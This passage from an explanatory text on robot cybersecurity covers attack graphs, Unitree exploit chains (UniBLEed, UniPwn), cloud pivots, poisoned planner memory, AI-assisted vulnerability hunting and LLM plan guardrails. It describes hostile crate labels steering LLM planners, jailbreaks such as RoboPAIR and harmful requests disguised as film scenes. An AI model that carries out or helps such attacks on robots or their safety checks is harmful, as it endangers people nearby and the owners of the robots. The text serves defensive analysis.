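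### When the connection fails

A remote stop button doesn't work if the network is down, so robots usually need permission to move that expires unless it is renewed. The edge server sends the robot a short message at regular intervals, and a timer on the robot, called a watchdog, triggers a stop if the messages cease. With a 200-millisecond watchdog and a 20-millisecond reaction time, the warehouse robot would travel at most 0.33 m before braking and 0.705 m in total. A shorter timeout would reduce that distance but cause more needless stops on busy Wi-Fi.

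A robot can continue its current motion through very short gaps in commands. Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements* says its arm needs each command within a millisecond. If one is missing, the arm continues with the same acceleration, and after 20 misses in a row it stops. At 1.5 m/s, an arm moves about 3 cm in those 20 milliseconds. If it kept moving at that speed during a half-second cloud outage, it would travel about 75 cm on old information.

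How a robot should stop depends on its body. A wheeled robot can brake and stay where it is, although one blocking a fire exit might first move slowly to a parking spot, if its on-board sensors can guide it safely. A humanoid has to stay standing. An arm should usually hold its position and keep its grip, because opening the gripper could drop a heavy crate on someone's foot.

Ding and colleagues cut the G1 humanoid's connection in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. That is encouraging, but 12 successes are too few to show that failures are rare. A robot with a 10% chance of falling in each trial would still have about a 28% chance of passing all 12.

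How soon the robot should stop depends on what has failed. If only the cloud planner is unreachable, the warehouse robot can safely finish driving to table 3, as long as its sensors and safety controller are working and the edge server is still managing traffic. It should then wait. If the edge server is also unreachable, the robot no longer has reliable information about where the other robots are going, so it should stop sooner. If its safety scanner fails, it should stop immediately, even if the network is working.

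When the connection returns, the robot should discard any queued commands, since somebody may have entered the aisle during the outage. Ding and colleagues' system also requires a person to approve the restart, which is sensible in a small cell with an operator beside it. For a large fleet with patchy Wi-Fi, a fresh command and a clear view from the on-board sensors may be enough, except after a stop triggered by a person or a safety sensor.

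These rules let anyone who can jam the Wi-Fi stop the robots. That could cost a warehouse a lot of money, but it is better than letting the robots drive on without supervision. The robot must not relax its other checks while it is offline, for example by accepting commands from anyone nearby without a login. Otherwise, an attacker could jam the network to take control. Ali and colleagues list certifying such fallback behaviour as an open problem for cloud-controlled machines, so a buyer should ask to see the robot lose its connection while it is moving and carrying a load.

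## How a compromise spreads from one part to the next

Most attackers start with something easier to get than control of a robot's motors, such as a customer account, a spot within Bluetooth range or a label on a crate, and work inward. A compromise propagates when influence or control over one part gives the attacker influence or control over another. An attacker influences a part by shaping its inputs, and controls it by deciding what it does.

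### What an attacker can reach

Security engineers often estimate how far an attack could spread by drawing an attack graph. In its simplest form, each part of the system is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if control of A is enough to gain control of B. The attacker's reach is everything the arrows lead to. To find it, an engineer lists the parts the attacker already controls, adds every part that an arrow leads to from that list, and repeats until the list stops growing:

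- R₀ = the parts the attacker starts with
- Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ plus every part with an arrow from something in Rₙ

These arrows miss much of what can go wrong in a robot, so it helps to add weaker ones for influence. Some of the warehouse's arrows would be:

| From | To | Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's update server | Robot's computer | Control | The robot installs the software it receives |
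| Robot's computer | Motor board | Control | The motor board executes every command |
| Edge server | Robot's computer | Influence | The server chooses tasks but can't install programs |
| Robot's computer | Edge server | Influence | The robot supplies images and progress reports |
| Crate label | Cloud planner | Influence | The planner reads the label |
| Cloud planner | Edge server | Influence | The server acts on the plan |

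If the update server also holds the key that signs updates, an attacker who takes over the server can reach the computer and the motor board in every robot of that model. The attacker can't reach the safety-rated controller unless the update program can write to its settings.

An attacker on the edge server could send every robot in the building to the wrong place, even though no control arrow leads out of that server. A graph that showed only control would not show this risk.

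If A controls B and B controls C, then A controls C. Influence, by contrast, usually weakens from one part to the next, because each part may ignore or correct what it receives. But influence can become control, as in LeRobot, where a message could start a program at either end of the link.

For some steps, an attacker needs two things at once, perhaps a technician's password and a support session that someone on site has opened. Drawing an arrow from the password alone would exaggerate the danger, but drawing no arrow would hide it. More detailed attack graphs therefore add a part to the attacker's reach only when every condition for taking it over is met.

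### Biba's integrity rule

In 1977 Kenneth Biba proposed a rule that would prevent a compromise from spreading to more trusted parts. It appeared in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Every program and every piece of data gets an integrity level, I, which is higher the more it deserves trust. Two conditions then apply:

- a program may read data only if I(data) ≥ I(program)
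- a program may write data only if I(program) ≥ I(data)

Less trusted data should not steer more trusted parts. If a system followed this rule everywhere, an attacker who compromised one part could move to equally or less trusted parts, but not to more trusted ones. The rule forbids influence as well as control, so it would rule out the arrow from the crate label to the planner.

A warehouse robot can't follow it, because the planner has to read labels to do its job. Biba's report also contained two other policies, though according to Young, in *Foundations of Computer Security*, only the strict version above had much continuing influence. One of the others, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read anything but then lowers its level to match the least trusted data it has read:

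new I(program) = min(I(program), I(data))

Under this policy, the planner's trust level would drop to that of a crate label as soon as it read one. The planner could then no longer write to anything more trusted, including the list of commands for the wheels. Either policy, strictly applied, would leave the robot unable to act on what it sees.

Biba's rule is still a good way to find the places that need attention. Wherever untrusted data influences a trusted part, the designers have made an exception to the rule, and they should be able to explain why the exception is necessary and what checks the data.

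Purdue University's lecture slides *Access Control* point out that a program can introduce bad data without having read any, whereas it can't leak a secret it has never read. A planner with a hidden behaviour from training could produce a dangerous plan even from trustworthy inputs. Biba's levels restrict how corruption spreads, but somebody still has to decide which programs deserve a high level.

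### Putting numbers on a chain

Because influence doesn't always succeed, it makes sense to give those arrows probabilities. Suppose a hostile label reaches the planner with probability 0.9, produces an unsafe plan with probability 0.5 if it does, and the unsafe plan passes the plan check with probability 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that one label causes an unsafe movement is then:

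0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

Now suppose the plan check is the same language model as the planner and reads the same context, including the label. Wording that fooled the planner will often fool the check too, so perhaps 90% of the unsafe plans pass:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405

The system still has a planner and a check, and its diagram looks the same, but attacks succeed 4.5 times as often.

An attacker can also keep trying. Over 20 independent attempts, each with a 0.09 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. With the shared check, it is more than 99.9%.

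Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if each was measured in cases where the earlier steps had already succeeded. The 0.2 has to be the rate at which the check passes unsafe plans that come from hostile labels. Testing the check on ordinary planning mistakes might give a quite different rate.

An average pass rate can also hide a weak spot. For example, the check might catch every plan that would cause a collision but pass every plan that puts cleaning fluid in a food carton. If carton plans made up a fifth of the unsafe plans in the test, the average pass rate would be 0.2. But the check would pass every plan from an attacker who aims only for the carton, and the attack would succeed 45% of the time if the other two numbers stayed the same.

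The chance is 85% only if the 20 labels are different. Copies of one label might all succeed or fail together, which would leave the chance at 9%.

The figure also assumes that nobody reacts to the failures. Each attempt has a 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 chance of producing a plan that the check blocks. If the staff investigate the first blocked plan and remove the label, the attacker wins only if a success comes before the first block:

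0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2

So the attacker's chance of success is at most 20%, however many labels they print. With the shared check, the same calculation gives 90%, because that check so rarely raises the alarm. Blocking a plan is therefore much more useful if somebody investigates why it was blocked.

### UniBLEed: from Bluetooth to the cloud to the next robot

On 27 August 2026, Olivier Laflamme, one of the two researchers who found the Go2's button flaw, published an attack chain he named UniBLEed. It ran from a Bluetooth radio through Unitree's cloud into a G1 EDU, the developer version of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot, and from there to a second robot. Each step depended on an assumption that turned out to be false. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

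1. The robot accepted Bluetooth connections without pairing, so anyone nearby could request an encrypted package that contained the robot's secret key. This seemed safe because only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the package.
2. The cloud decrypted the package for any logged-in Unitree account, and accounts were free. It assumed that whoever asked about a robot owned it.
3. The robot treated anyone with the key as its owner, and gave them access to its Wi-Fi setup functions.
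4. The setup software assumed that the settings it received would fit in the memory set aside for them. Because it didn't check, an attacker could run a program with full administrator rights on the computer that controls the robot's walking.
5. The compromised robot had a Bluetooth radio of its own, so it could repeat the attack on another G1 within range.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's description of the cloud's private key as "the security boundary Unitree appears to have relied on". The encryption held, but Unitree's cloud used its own authority to decrypt for people who had no right to the result. This made it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

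An attacker had to be within Bluetooth range of the robot to get the package, and needed access to Unitree's cloud service to open it. They could log in to the service remotely.

An attacker could exploit the companion flaw, CVE-2026-76639, with only a connection to the robot's local network. The robot's chatbot service accepted uploaded files without properly checking where they would be saved, and another service ran programs from a folder on the assumption that nobody else could write to it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 8.7 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for the Bluetooth chain.

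According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the companion flaw is a complete attack on its own, but Laflamme also used it in the Bluetooth chain to reveal the robot's memory layout, which made step 4 reliable. Two flaws listed separately in a database can therefore be more useful to an attacker together than their individual scores suggest.

According to Laflamme, an attacker who controlled the computer that runs the robot's walking could spy through its cameras and microphones, tamper with the movement software or switch off collision detection. These abilities follow fairly directly from having administrator rights. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so a collision could do serious damage.

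#### How far it could spread

Laflamme tested the attack on two G1 robots in one room and showed that it could spread from one to the other. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeats the stronger claim that the attack could keep spreading from robot to robot indefinitely, which nobody has tested.

This is open to doubt because each robot had its own key, so each new infection needed another request to Unitree's cloud. Unitree could have noticed dozens of key requests from one account and blocked it, or switched off the service.

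Because robots move around, an attack can spread between two that never meet by way of a third. If robot A shares a charging area with B in the morning, and B passes C in the afternoon, an attack that starts in A can reach C by evening. A map of which robots are in range of each other at noon would therefore understate the danger. The order of meetings also matters, since an attack that started in C that afternoon couldn't reach A until B met A again.

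#### What Unitree fixed

Laflamme found the cloud flaw in May. Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before the details became public, and paid a $5,000 bounty for the two attacks on 6 August. Paganini reports that Laflamme considered the collaboration close to ideal.

The check breaks the exact chain Laflamme tested, but according to The Hacker News, someone who has an account bound to the target robot, or who already has its key, could still use the later steps. If a company registers all its robots to one account, a thief with that login would presumably pass the new check for every robot, so the company should protect the account carefully.

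The errors on the robot took longer to fix. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the chain, although Laflamme has not checked this. Owners should install it, because without it they rely on the cloud check alone.

### UniPwn: one key for a whole product line

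A year earlier, Unitree's robots had a similar flaw that didn't involve the cloud. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed it on 20 September 2025 under the name UniPwn. It affected the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

All these robots used the same built-in keys to protect Bluetooth setup, and Makris had published them that July. Anyone with the keys could pass as an authenticated user. The robots also did not check the Wi-Fi name and password for commands, so an attacker could enter commands there that would run with administrator rights. The same flaw affected four models because, according to NVD, Unitree derives the firmware for all its robots from a single codebase.

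| | UniPwn, 2025 | UniBLEed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots affected | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | G1 EDU |
| Key | The same in every robot | Different for each robot |
| Help needed from the cloud | None | Decrypting each robot's key |
| What researchers demonstrated | Takeover of a robot, with a published example that rebooted it | Takeover, and spread between two robots |
| Where a fix could break the chain | On each robot | In the cloud, for all robots at once |

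UniPwn was probably the better basis for a worm, a program that spreads by itself. An attacker with the shared key could break into any vulnerable robot in range, with or without an internet connection. Makris warned that the robots could easily infect each other, but the published example did not do this.

The separate keys of 2026 were an improvement, even though the cloud leaked them, because attackers had to go through a service that Unitree controlled and could fix in one place. With a shared key, the company had to update the software on each robot.

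Unitree also handled the two reports very differently. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025 and say it stopped responding in July. On 29 September, after they went public, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Makris also warned that an attacker could plant a program in the robot's startup routine and prevent the owner from installing new firmware. The robot would then stay compromised even after Unitree released a fix. An owner who updates a robot after an attack has to be sure that the update replaced the attacker's software. This is hard to confirm from the version number the robot reports, because that number comes from software that may still be compromised.

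### From the robot to the rest of the building

A robot usually sits inside the firewall and has a valid password for the Wi-Fi. It can also carry its radios past locked doors to places an outsider's laptop couldn't reach. An attacker who has taken over a robot may therefore be more interested in using it to attack the computers around it than in controlling its arms.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1 as a route into other systems by installing an AI security-testing agent on the robot's own computer. From there, the agent mapped the robot's live connections, identified services in Unitree's cloud and drew up possible ways to attack them. A message server rejected its attempt to log in anonymously. The agent also prepared logins using the robot's certificate, but the researchers did not let it try them, for ethical reasons.

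The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can use a robot to scout its maker's systems. It doesn't show that the attack would have succeeded, because it stopped before the step that would have tested this. The paper also warns that a compromised humanoid could move through facilities cut off from the internet, but reports no test of this.

In a ten-minute recording from the same study, made when nobody had attacked the robot, the G1 sent reports every five minutes on its battery, joints, orientation and running software without notifying the user. The paper calls the robot a surveillance "trojan horse", and it had microphone, camera and laser-scanner data available internally. But the researchers could not confirm from their limited inspection that this data left the robot.

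The paper's traffic figures make this harder to judge. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes, which averages roughly 120 bits a second over five minutes, but the measured rate on the main connection was about a million bits a second. Either the robot was sending a lot of other data or the higher figure was a short peak, and the paper doesn't show which.

According to Pandaily, Unitree says its robots work offline by default, and that those connected to the internet send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the local region. The researchers, however, describe the servers they observed as Chinese infrastructure. A warehouse could find out what its own robot sends, and where, by recording the traffic for longer than ten minutes.

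#### From one lawnmower to 267

An attacker who controls a robot can also reach its maker's servers and, from there, other customers' robots. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (*Cybersecurity AI*, March 2026) described such a case in the Neomow, a robot lawnmower made by Hookii. They took full control of one mower from the local network through an open maintenance service. On the mower they found a login for Hookii's message server that was the same in every mower, and the server still had its default administrator password.

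They could see 267 connected mowers through that server and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. A person supervised the tests and stepped in when the tests reached the makers' cloud systems, so 267 is the number of mowers within reach, not the number actually driven.

Unlike UniBLEed, this path runs from one robot up to the cloud and back down to all the others. It doesn't depend on distance, so a compromise can pass between mowers in different countries in two steps. The Neomow also had its own mobile-data connection, so not all of its traffic would have passed through a firewall on the owner's Wi-Fi.

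In the warehouse, the edge server could play the same role as Hookii's server. If an attacker who controls one robot can take over the edge server, for example through a flaw in the software that opens camera images, they are then one step away from every other robot in the fleet.

### Poisoned memory

Attacks can also spread forward in time. Many planners keep notes between tasks, so that a robot can remember that an aisle is blocked or that packing table 3 has moved. The design that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse has a store for this, which keeps task context and intermediate results from one planning cycle to the next. With memory included, the planner's work looks like this:

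- plan = G(instruction, observations, memory)
- new memory = U(old memory, observations, plan)

If a hostile label influences the planner once, it may also affect what the planner saves to memory. The next plan then depends on that memory, even if someone has thrown the crate away. For example, a label might lead the planner to record that "staff have approved the shortcut past the loading bay". If the robot takes the shortcut a week later, the reason won't appear in that day's images or requests.

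Under the Biba integrity model, the note should keep the low integrity level of the label it came from. But the planner's summary may not mention the label, and the note is stored in the owner's database beside notes that the staff wrote. The note is then likely to influence later plans more than the original label would.

How long the influence lasts depends on how the system clears its memory. If each note has a 5% chance of being deleted or overwritten after every planning cycle, a hostile note will affect an average of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 cycles. The attacker therefore gets an average of 20 chances to do harm after getting past the planner once. These chances are less independent than those from 20 different labels, since the note stays the same, but the tasks and surroundings change, so a note that is harmless in one cycle may be dangerous in a later one.

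Shared memory also lets a compromise spread from one robot to another. If the edge server keeps one set of notes for the whole fleet, a label that one robot reads can change the plans of robots that were never near the label.

So far, there is less evidence for attacks through a robot's memory than for the other routes. Azdoufal changed an Eiliko's behaviour by editing its memory directly through a badly protected server, which shows that planted memories can work. Planting a false memory through something the robot sees is harder, because the planner has to select it for storage.

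### AI agents and the cost of the first step

Until recently, obscurity gave robots some protection. An attacker had to learn unusual hardware and messaging systems before finding a flaw, which was hardly worth the effort for a window-cleaning robot. AI agents have greatly reduced that effort.

Besides the lawnmower, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a Hypershell powered exoskeleton, which helps its wearer walk, and a HOBOT window cleaner. They gave their agent, CAI, only the name of each product. With a human operator guiding it, the agent found 38 flaws in about 7 hours: 9 in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The researchers rated 30 of the 38 as high or critical severity. One danger they identified was that someone within Bluetooth range might switch off the window cleaner's suction while it was attached to a window.

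They estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours for the same three robots, nearly five times as long. That is a large saving, but the paper's abstract implies a much larger one by saying that such flaws would previously have required months of research. The times are approximate, and the paper says they are not controlled measurements. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and they had a lot of experience with robots, so a beginner might not have done as well.

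Most of the flaws were basic, such as missing logins and passwords shared by every unit. Even an agent of modest ability could find them, provided it was cheap enough to run that someone would bother.

A rough condition for an attack to be worth attempting is:

chance of success × value to the attacker > cost

If the cost falls to a fifth, robots worth only a fifth as much become worth attacking. This probably matters most for products from small makers, which no expert has examined. The lower cost also helps defenders, since a maker can run the same agent before selling the robot, but the maker has to act on the results. When the researchers tried to report their findings, Hypershell replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

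A long attack path may once have protected a robot because nobody would spend days working through it. It protects the robot much less if an AI agent can help someone follow it in a few hours. The agent can do this without creating new weaknesses, because the weak password or missing check was already there.

### Does whoever holds the cloud hold the robot?

With so many attacks passing through a maker's servers, it is tempting to conclude that whoever holds the cloud holds the robot. Set out in full, the argument is:

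1. The robot accepts commands, plans or software from the cloud.
2. An attacker who controls the cloud can send anything the cloud can send.
3. What the cloud can send is enough to decide what the robot does.
4. Nothing in the robot or on the site can refuse it.
5. Therefore, whoever controls the cloud controls the robot.

Hookii's message server could command every mower connected to it. Pandaily describes an earlier case in which hackers obtained the management keys for an outside cloud service that Unitree's discontinued Go1 used for remote connections, and used them to take control of robots.

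Most robots in this class accept what the cloud sends them, but not all do, and not all the time. A robot that works offline accepts nothing from the cloud until somebody connects it. Even in UniBLEed, where the attack depended on a mistake in the cloud, the attacker also had to get within Bluetooth range.

The cloud side of a robot is often several systems, and an attacker who takes over one may not control the others. The company that runs the planner may have no access to the update server run by the robot's maker, and that server may not hold the key that signs the updates. If the maker keeps the key on a separate, offline machine, an attacker who takes over the update server can withhold updates, or perhaps send an old one, but can't create a new one that the robot will accept.

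Whether the third premise is true depends on which cloud service the attacker controls. Software updates can change nearly everything a robot does, and NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that, as of February 2026, Unitree's robots would accept altered updates. The premise was true for those robots, at least if the attacker could deliver the file. An attacker who controls a cloud planner that can only pick from a list of errands has much less power. They can send the warehouse robot to the wrong shelf, but they can't change the software that keeps it from hitting the shelf.

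The argument usually fails, or should fail, at the fourth premise. A safety-rated controller that the cloud can't reprogram will stop the robot for a person in the aisle no matter who sent the command. The attacker can still do harm with slow, gentle movements, such as putting the wrong chemical in a box. If the cloud can change the controller's settings, the premise is true and the conclusion follows.

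The slogan describes some robots accurately and others poorly. It also misleads people who infer from it that a robot is safe if its cloud is secure. Even if Unitree's cloud had been perfectly secure in 2025, UniPwn would still have worked on any vulnerable robot within Bluetooth range.

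## Ways to stop a compromise, and how well they work

A defence can remove an arrow from the attack graph, so that control of one part no longer gives an attacker control of the next, or make that step less likely to succeed. Most defences affect only one or two arrows. For example, a firewall between the warehouse's office computers and its robots doesn't block a hostile crate label, because the label reaches the planner through a camera.

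| Defence | Arrow it removes or weakens | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network | From a stranger's laptop to the robot | Bluetooth, the maker's link, anything the cameras see |
| Permissions in ROS 2 | From one program to topics it has no need to use | Programs with valid credentials |
| Isolated programs | From one program to the rest of its computer | False data sent through a permitted channel |
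| Checked updates | From whoever delivers a file to the robot | Bad software that the maker signed |
| Plan check | From the planner to the robot | Plans that break no rule the check can apply |
| Simple trusted controller | From any other software to a dangerous movement | Harm done with gentle movements |

### Separate networks and isolated programs

An owner can put the robots on their own network and connect it to the rest of the building through a single gateway. This would have kept most of a building's devices from reaching the Unitree Go2's button flaw, but it would not have stopped UniPwn, which used Bluetooth. A compromised robot can still attack others on the same network, so the gateway should also block traffic between robots that only need to communicate with the edge server.

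Isolation does something similar inside one computer. An engineer can run the bought-in object tracker in a container, which gives a program its own restricted view of the files and the network. The tracker then can't read the navigation software's keys or overwrite the file that holds the speed limit. A container can also cap a program's processor time, which helps keep that program from delaying a balance loop. But containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, and an attacker who finds a flaw there may be able to escape the container.

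Isolation also doesn't stop the tracker from reporting a false distance on the topic it is supposed to use, and it doesn't control what other programs do with the data they receive. Pandya, Kumar and colleagues built Picaros to address the second problem, in *Decentralized Information-Flow Control for ROS2*. With this kind of control, a warehouse could let the navigation software use camera images but keep them out of the logs sent to the maker.

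### How SROS2 gives each program its own permissions

By default, ROS 2 lets any program on the network join in and publish. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, describe the tools that change this. An owner who uses them goes through roughly these steps:

1. The owner creates a certificate authority. It consists of a private key that signs files and a public certificate that robots use to check the signatures. The robots don't need the private key to run, so the owner can keep it offline.
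2. The owner sorts the robot's programs into enclaves. All the programs in an enclave share one identity and one set of permissions.
3. The tools create a key and a certificate for each enclave, and the authority signs the certificate.
4. The owner lists the topics each enclave may publish and read, and the authority signs the list.
5. The authority also signs a governance file, which sets rules for the whole system, such as refusing programs without a certificate.
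6. The owner copies the signed files and each enclave's private key to the robot.
7. When a program starts, DDS checks the signatures on its files.
8. When two programs connect, each proves that it holds the key matching its certificate. They then agree on a secret for encrypting their messages.

The certificates provide authentication, and the signed lists provide authorisation. According to *Understanding the security keystore* in the ROS 2 documentation, adding a single space to a signed permission file invalidates it. If the owner has switched on enforcement, the program then won't start. The tools use elliptic-curve keys, and in the documentation's example the authority's certificate is valid for ten years.

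In the warehouse, the camera program would be allowed to publish images but not wheel speeds. An attacker who took it over could send false pictures but couldn't drive the robot directly.

SROS2 can draft the permissions by observing a running robot, which spares the owner the tedium of listing every topic by hand. The owner should still read the draft, because it may omit a topic that the robot uses only in emergencies or grant permissions to a malicious program that was already running. In 2022 the tools could not deliver the files to a fleet, so owners had to arrange secure delivery themselves.

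### A Unitree Go2 with three defences

Mejía, Cervera and Marín (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, combined network separation, SROS2 enforcement and software containers on a Unitree Go2 Pro robot dog. They connected the robot to a private Wi-Fi network run by a small onboard computer, a Jetson Orin Nano, which was also the gateway to the outside network.

| Measured on the Jetson | Without the defences | With them |
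|---|---|---|
| Average processor use | 31.3% | 40.1% |
| Peak processor use | 64.8% | 89.0% |
| Average memory use | 1,887 MB | 1,958 MB |
| Peak memory use | 2,186 MB | 3,113 MB |

Memory use peaked at startup, while the software was loading keys and opening secure connections. A processor that reaches 89% has little room left for other work, such as a vision model, even though the averages seem manageable. These figures come from one representative run of about 15 minutes per setup. Mejía and colleagues don't present the design as suitable for strict real-time control. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that the extra work per message matters most for control topics that carry 100 to 1,000 messages a second.

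The researchers then tried six attacks from a computer on the outside Wi-Fi: sending speed commands, reading topics, listing topics, scanning for the robot, connecting to it directly and altering its security files. All six failed. Two other computers with valid credentials could use the system normally on the same Wi-Fi, which is useful evidence that the attacks failed because of missing credentials rather than a bad connection.

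The attacking computer never had valid credentials, though, and Mejía and colleagues did not test flooding or interception. They also put all the robot's programs in one enclave, and the containers shared one store of keys, so an attacker who took over the camera program would have the same identity as the program that drives the robot. The experiment supports using these defences against attackers without valid credentials, but it doesn't show that they would contain an attacker who has them.

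### Robots that keep their old permissions

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, studied an attacker who controls one legitimate robot in a fleet. They built a formal model of how ROS 2 programs communicate, searched it automatically for violations of the security rules, and found four weaknesses.

| Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A robot can keep an old permission file and use it after the owner has withdrawn the permission | ROS 2's developers documented how to revoke certificates by hand |
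| A robot can refuse to restart a program, so new permissions never take effect | The owner can make every program leave and rejoin |
| Default settings sign some messages without encrypting them, which reveals who communicates with whom | Patches existed, but the main release did not yet include them |
| Sample permission files list other programs' permissions too | The owner can write narrower files |

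In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot kept its access to doors in areas it had already left and closed them on other robots. In a test with three real TurtleBots in a copy of a warehouse setup, a malicious robot sent false positions for another robot, and the control station then planned a bad route for the victim. The victim hit walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was off, but when it was on, the victim stopped and was only delayed. The attack got past SROS2 both times.

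Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* describes a later improvement to SROS2, support for revocation lists, which name certificates that robots should no longer accept. To use a list against the first weakness, an owner has to issue a new certificate whenever permissions change, add the old certificate to the list and get the list to the other robots. Deng and colleagues argue that nobody can fully patch the first two weaknesses, because an owner can't constantly monitor every robot over an unreliable network.

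SROS2 also can't help if the tool that creates the keys sends copies to an attacker, as the tampered package did in the QCar2 experiment.

### Updates that the robot checks

A signature check stops an attacker who can deliver an update but can't sign it. Two further precautions are easy to add. The robot can refuse any version older than the one it has, so an attacker can't reintroduce a fixed flaw by sending an old update with a valid signature. To undo a bad update, the maker then has to sign the old software again under a new version number. The warehouse can also install each update on one robot first and wait a few days before updating the rest.

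Waiting to update the other robots limits the damage from a bad update, but it also delays their security fixes and probably won't reveal a hidden trigger. Ali and colleagues recommend treating a model trained or updated in the cloud as safety-relevant software, with validation, an audit trail and a way to restore the previous version.

### What a plan check compares

A plan check compares a proposed plan with some standard. Its value depends on who sets that standard and what the check can see.

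| Compared with | Who sets the standard | What the check needs to see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of allowed skills and places | The owner | The plan | An allowed errand for the wrong person |
| Written safety rules | The designer or owner | The plan and a map of people and objects | A harm that nobody wrote a rule for |
| The original request | The user | The plan and the request | A harmful request |
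| A language model's judgement | Mostly the model's developer | The plan and a description of the scene | A harm that looks ordinary |

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes two checks on a robot's actions or plans. A system called ROSClaw checks actions against limits that its owner can configure. In tests, language models differed by up to 4.8-fold in how often they proposed actions outside those limits. In another study, using a second call to a vision-language model to compare the robot's plan with the original command substantially reduced attacks from text placed in the scene.

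### RoboGuard: rules that adapt to the map

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, gave RoboGuard three written rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone and stay out of hazardous areas. A rule like "don't harm anyone" is too vague to test a plan against directly, so RoboGuard first makes the rules specific to the robot's surroundings.

1. The robot maintains a map that lists places, objects, people and the routes between them.
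2. A language model reads the rules, the map and a list of the robot's skills. It never receives the user's request.
3. It turns each rule into formal constraints. For a hazardous area called region 1, one would be G(¬goto(region 1)), which means "at all times, do not go to region 1".
4. Ordinary software combines the constraints into one condition, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and".
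5. The software goes through the proposed plan one action at a time and tests whether it satisfies φ_safe. If the plan fails, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies φ_safe, but not that φ_safe contains the right constraints. In their tests, the failures came from constraints that the language model missed, such as one that depended on realising that a hammer can be a weapon.

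They tested 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated surroundings, with these results:

| Attack | Succeeded without RoboGuard | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request disguised as part of a film | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted using RoboGuard's decisions | Not applicable | 2.5% |
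| RoboPAIR, adapted using its map and constraints too | Not applicable | 5.2% |

Testing a defence against adapted attacks is good practice, because real attackers will adjust to it. But RoboPAIR had only five rounds to refine each attack, so an attacker who took more rounds might succeed more often.

On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 RoboPAIR attacks and allowed all ten safe tasks. Ten tasks are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%. The safe tasks, such as counting chairs or inspecting a plant, were also fairly easy to recognise as safe.

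Tests on the real robot also showed how much the check depends on the map. When the researchers ordered the robot to collide with a person, RoboGuard at first allowed it to explore, because nobody was on the map. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept the robot away. RoboGuard would not have added that constraint if the cameras had missed the person.

#### Results from other researchers

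RoboGuard did much worse in other people's tests. With Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 as the planner, it reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31%, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite*. Attacks that described a harmful act in harmless words still succeeded 94% of the time. RoboGuard doesn't read the user's request, so the wording can't have affected it directly, but the resulting plans probably broke none of its constraints. In *RoboJailBench* (2026), the benchmark behind these figures, the robot still completed every safe task in categories such as permissions and social offences.

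*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared six such checks in a simulated home, using 300 dangerous instructions and five kinds of attack. With GPT-4o as the planner, the harm occurred in 47.7% of cases without a check and 23.9% with RoboGuard. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of cases, so blocking can't explain the whole drop of 24 percentage points. Some plans may have failed for other reasons.

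RoboGuard's original tests used a robot that drove around and inspected things, so most of the harmful plans concerned where it went. A household robot can also pour, heat and switch things on, so the rules have much more to cover, which may explain part of the gap. Owners should test a plan check on the tasks their own robot can do rather than rely on a published success rate.

Giving a safety check more information can make it less effective. With EMBGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe instructions and plans, harm occurred in 19.6% of all cases when the model read only the text of the plan, and in 31.2% when it also received the camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image weakened the effect of the warning signs in the text.

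### PROTEA and false alarms

Some harmful plans consist of steps that are each harmless. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table and, many steps later, serve coffee in it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) is meant to catch such plans without written rules. It first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. A language model then judges each action in turn, using a record of what has happened so far. After each action it accepts, a second call to the model updates the state of the room, so the record would still show that the cup contains bleach.

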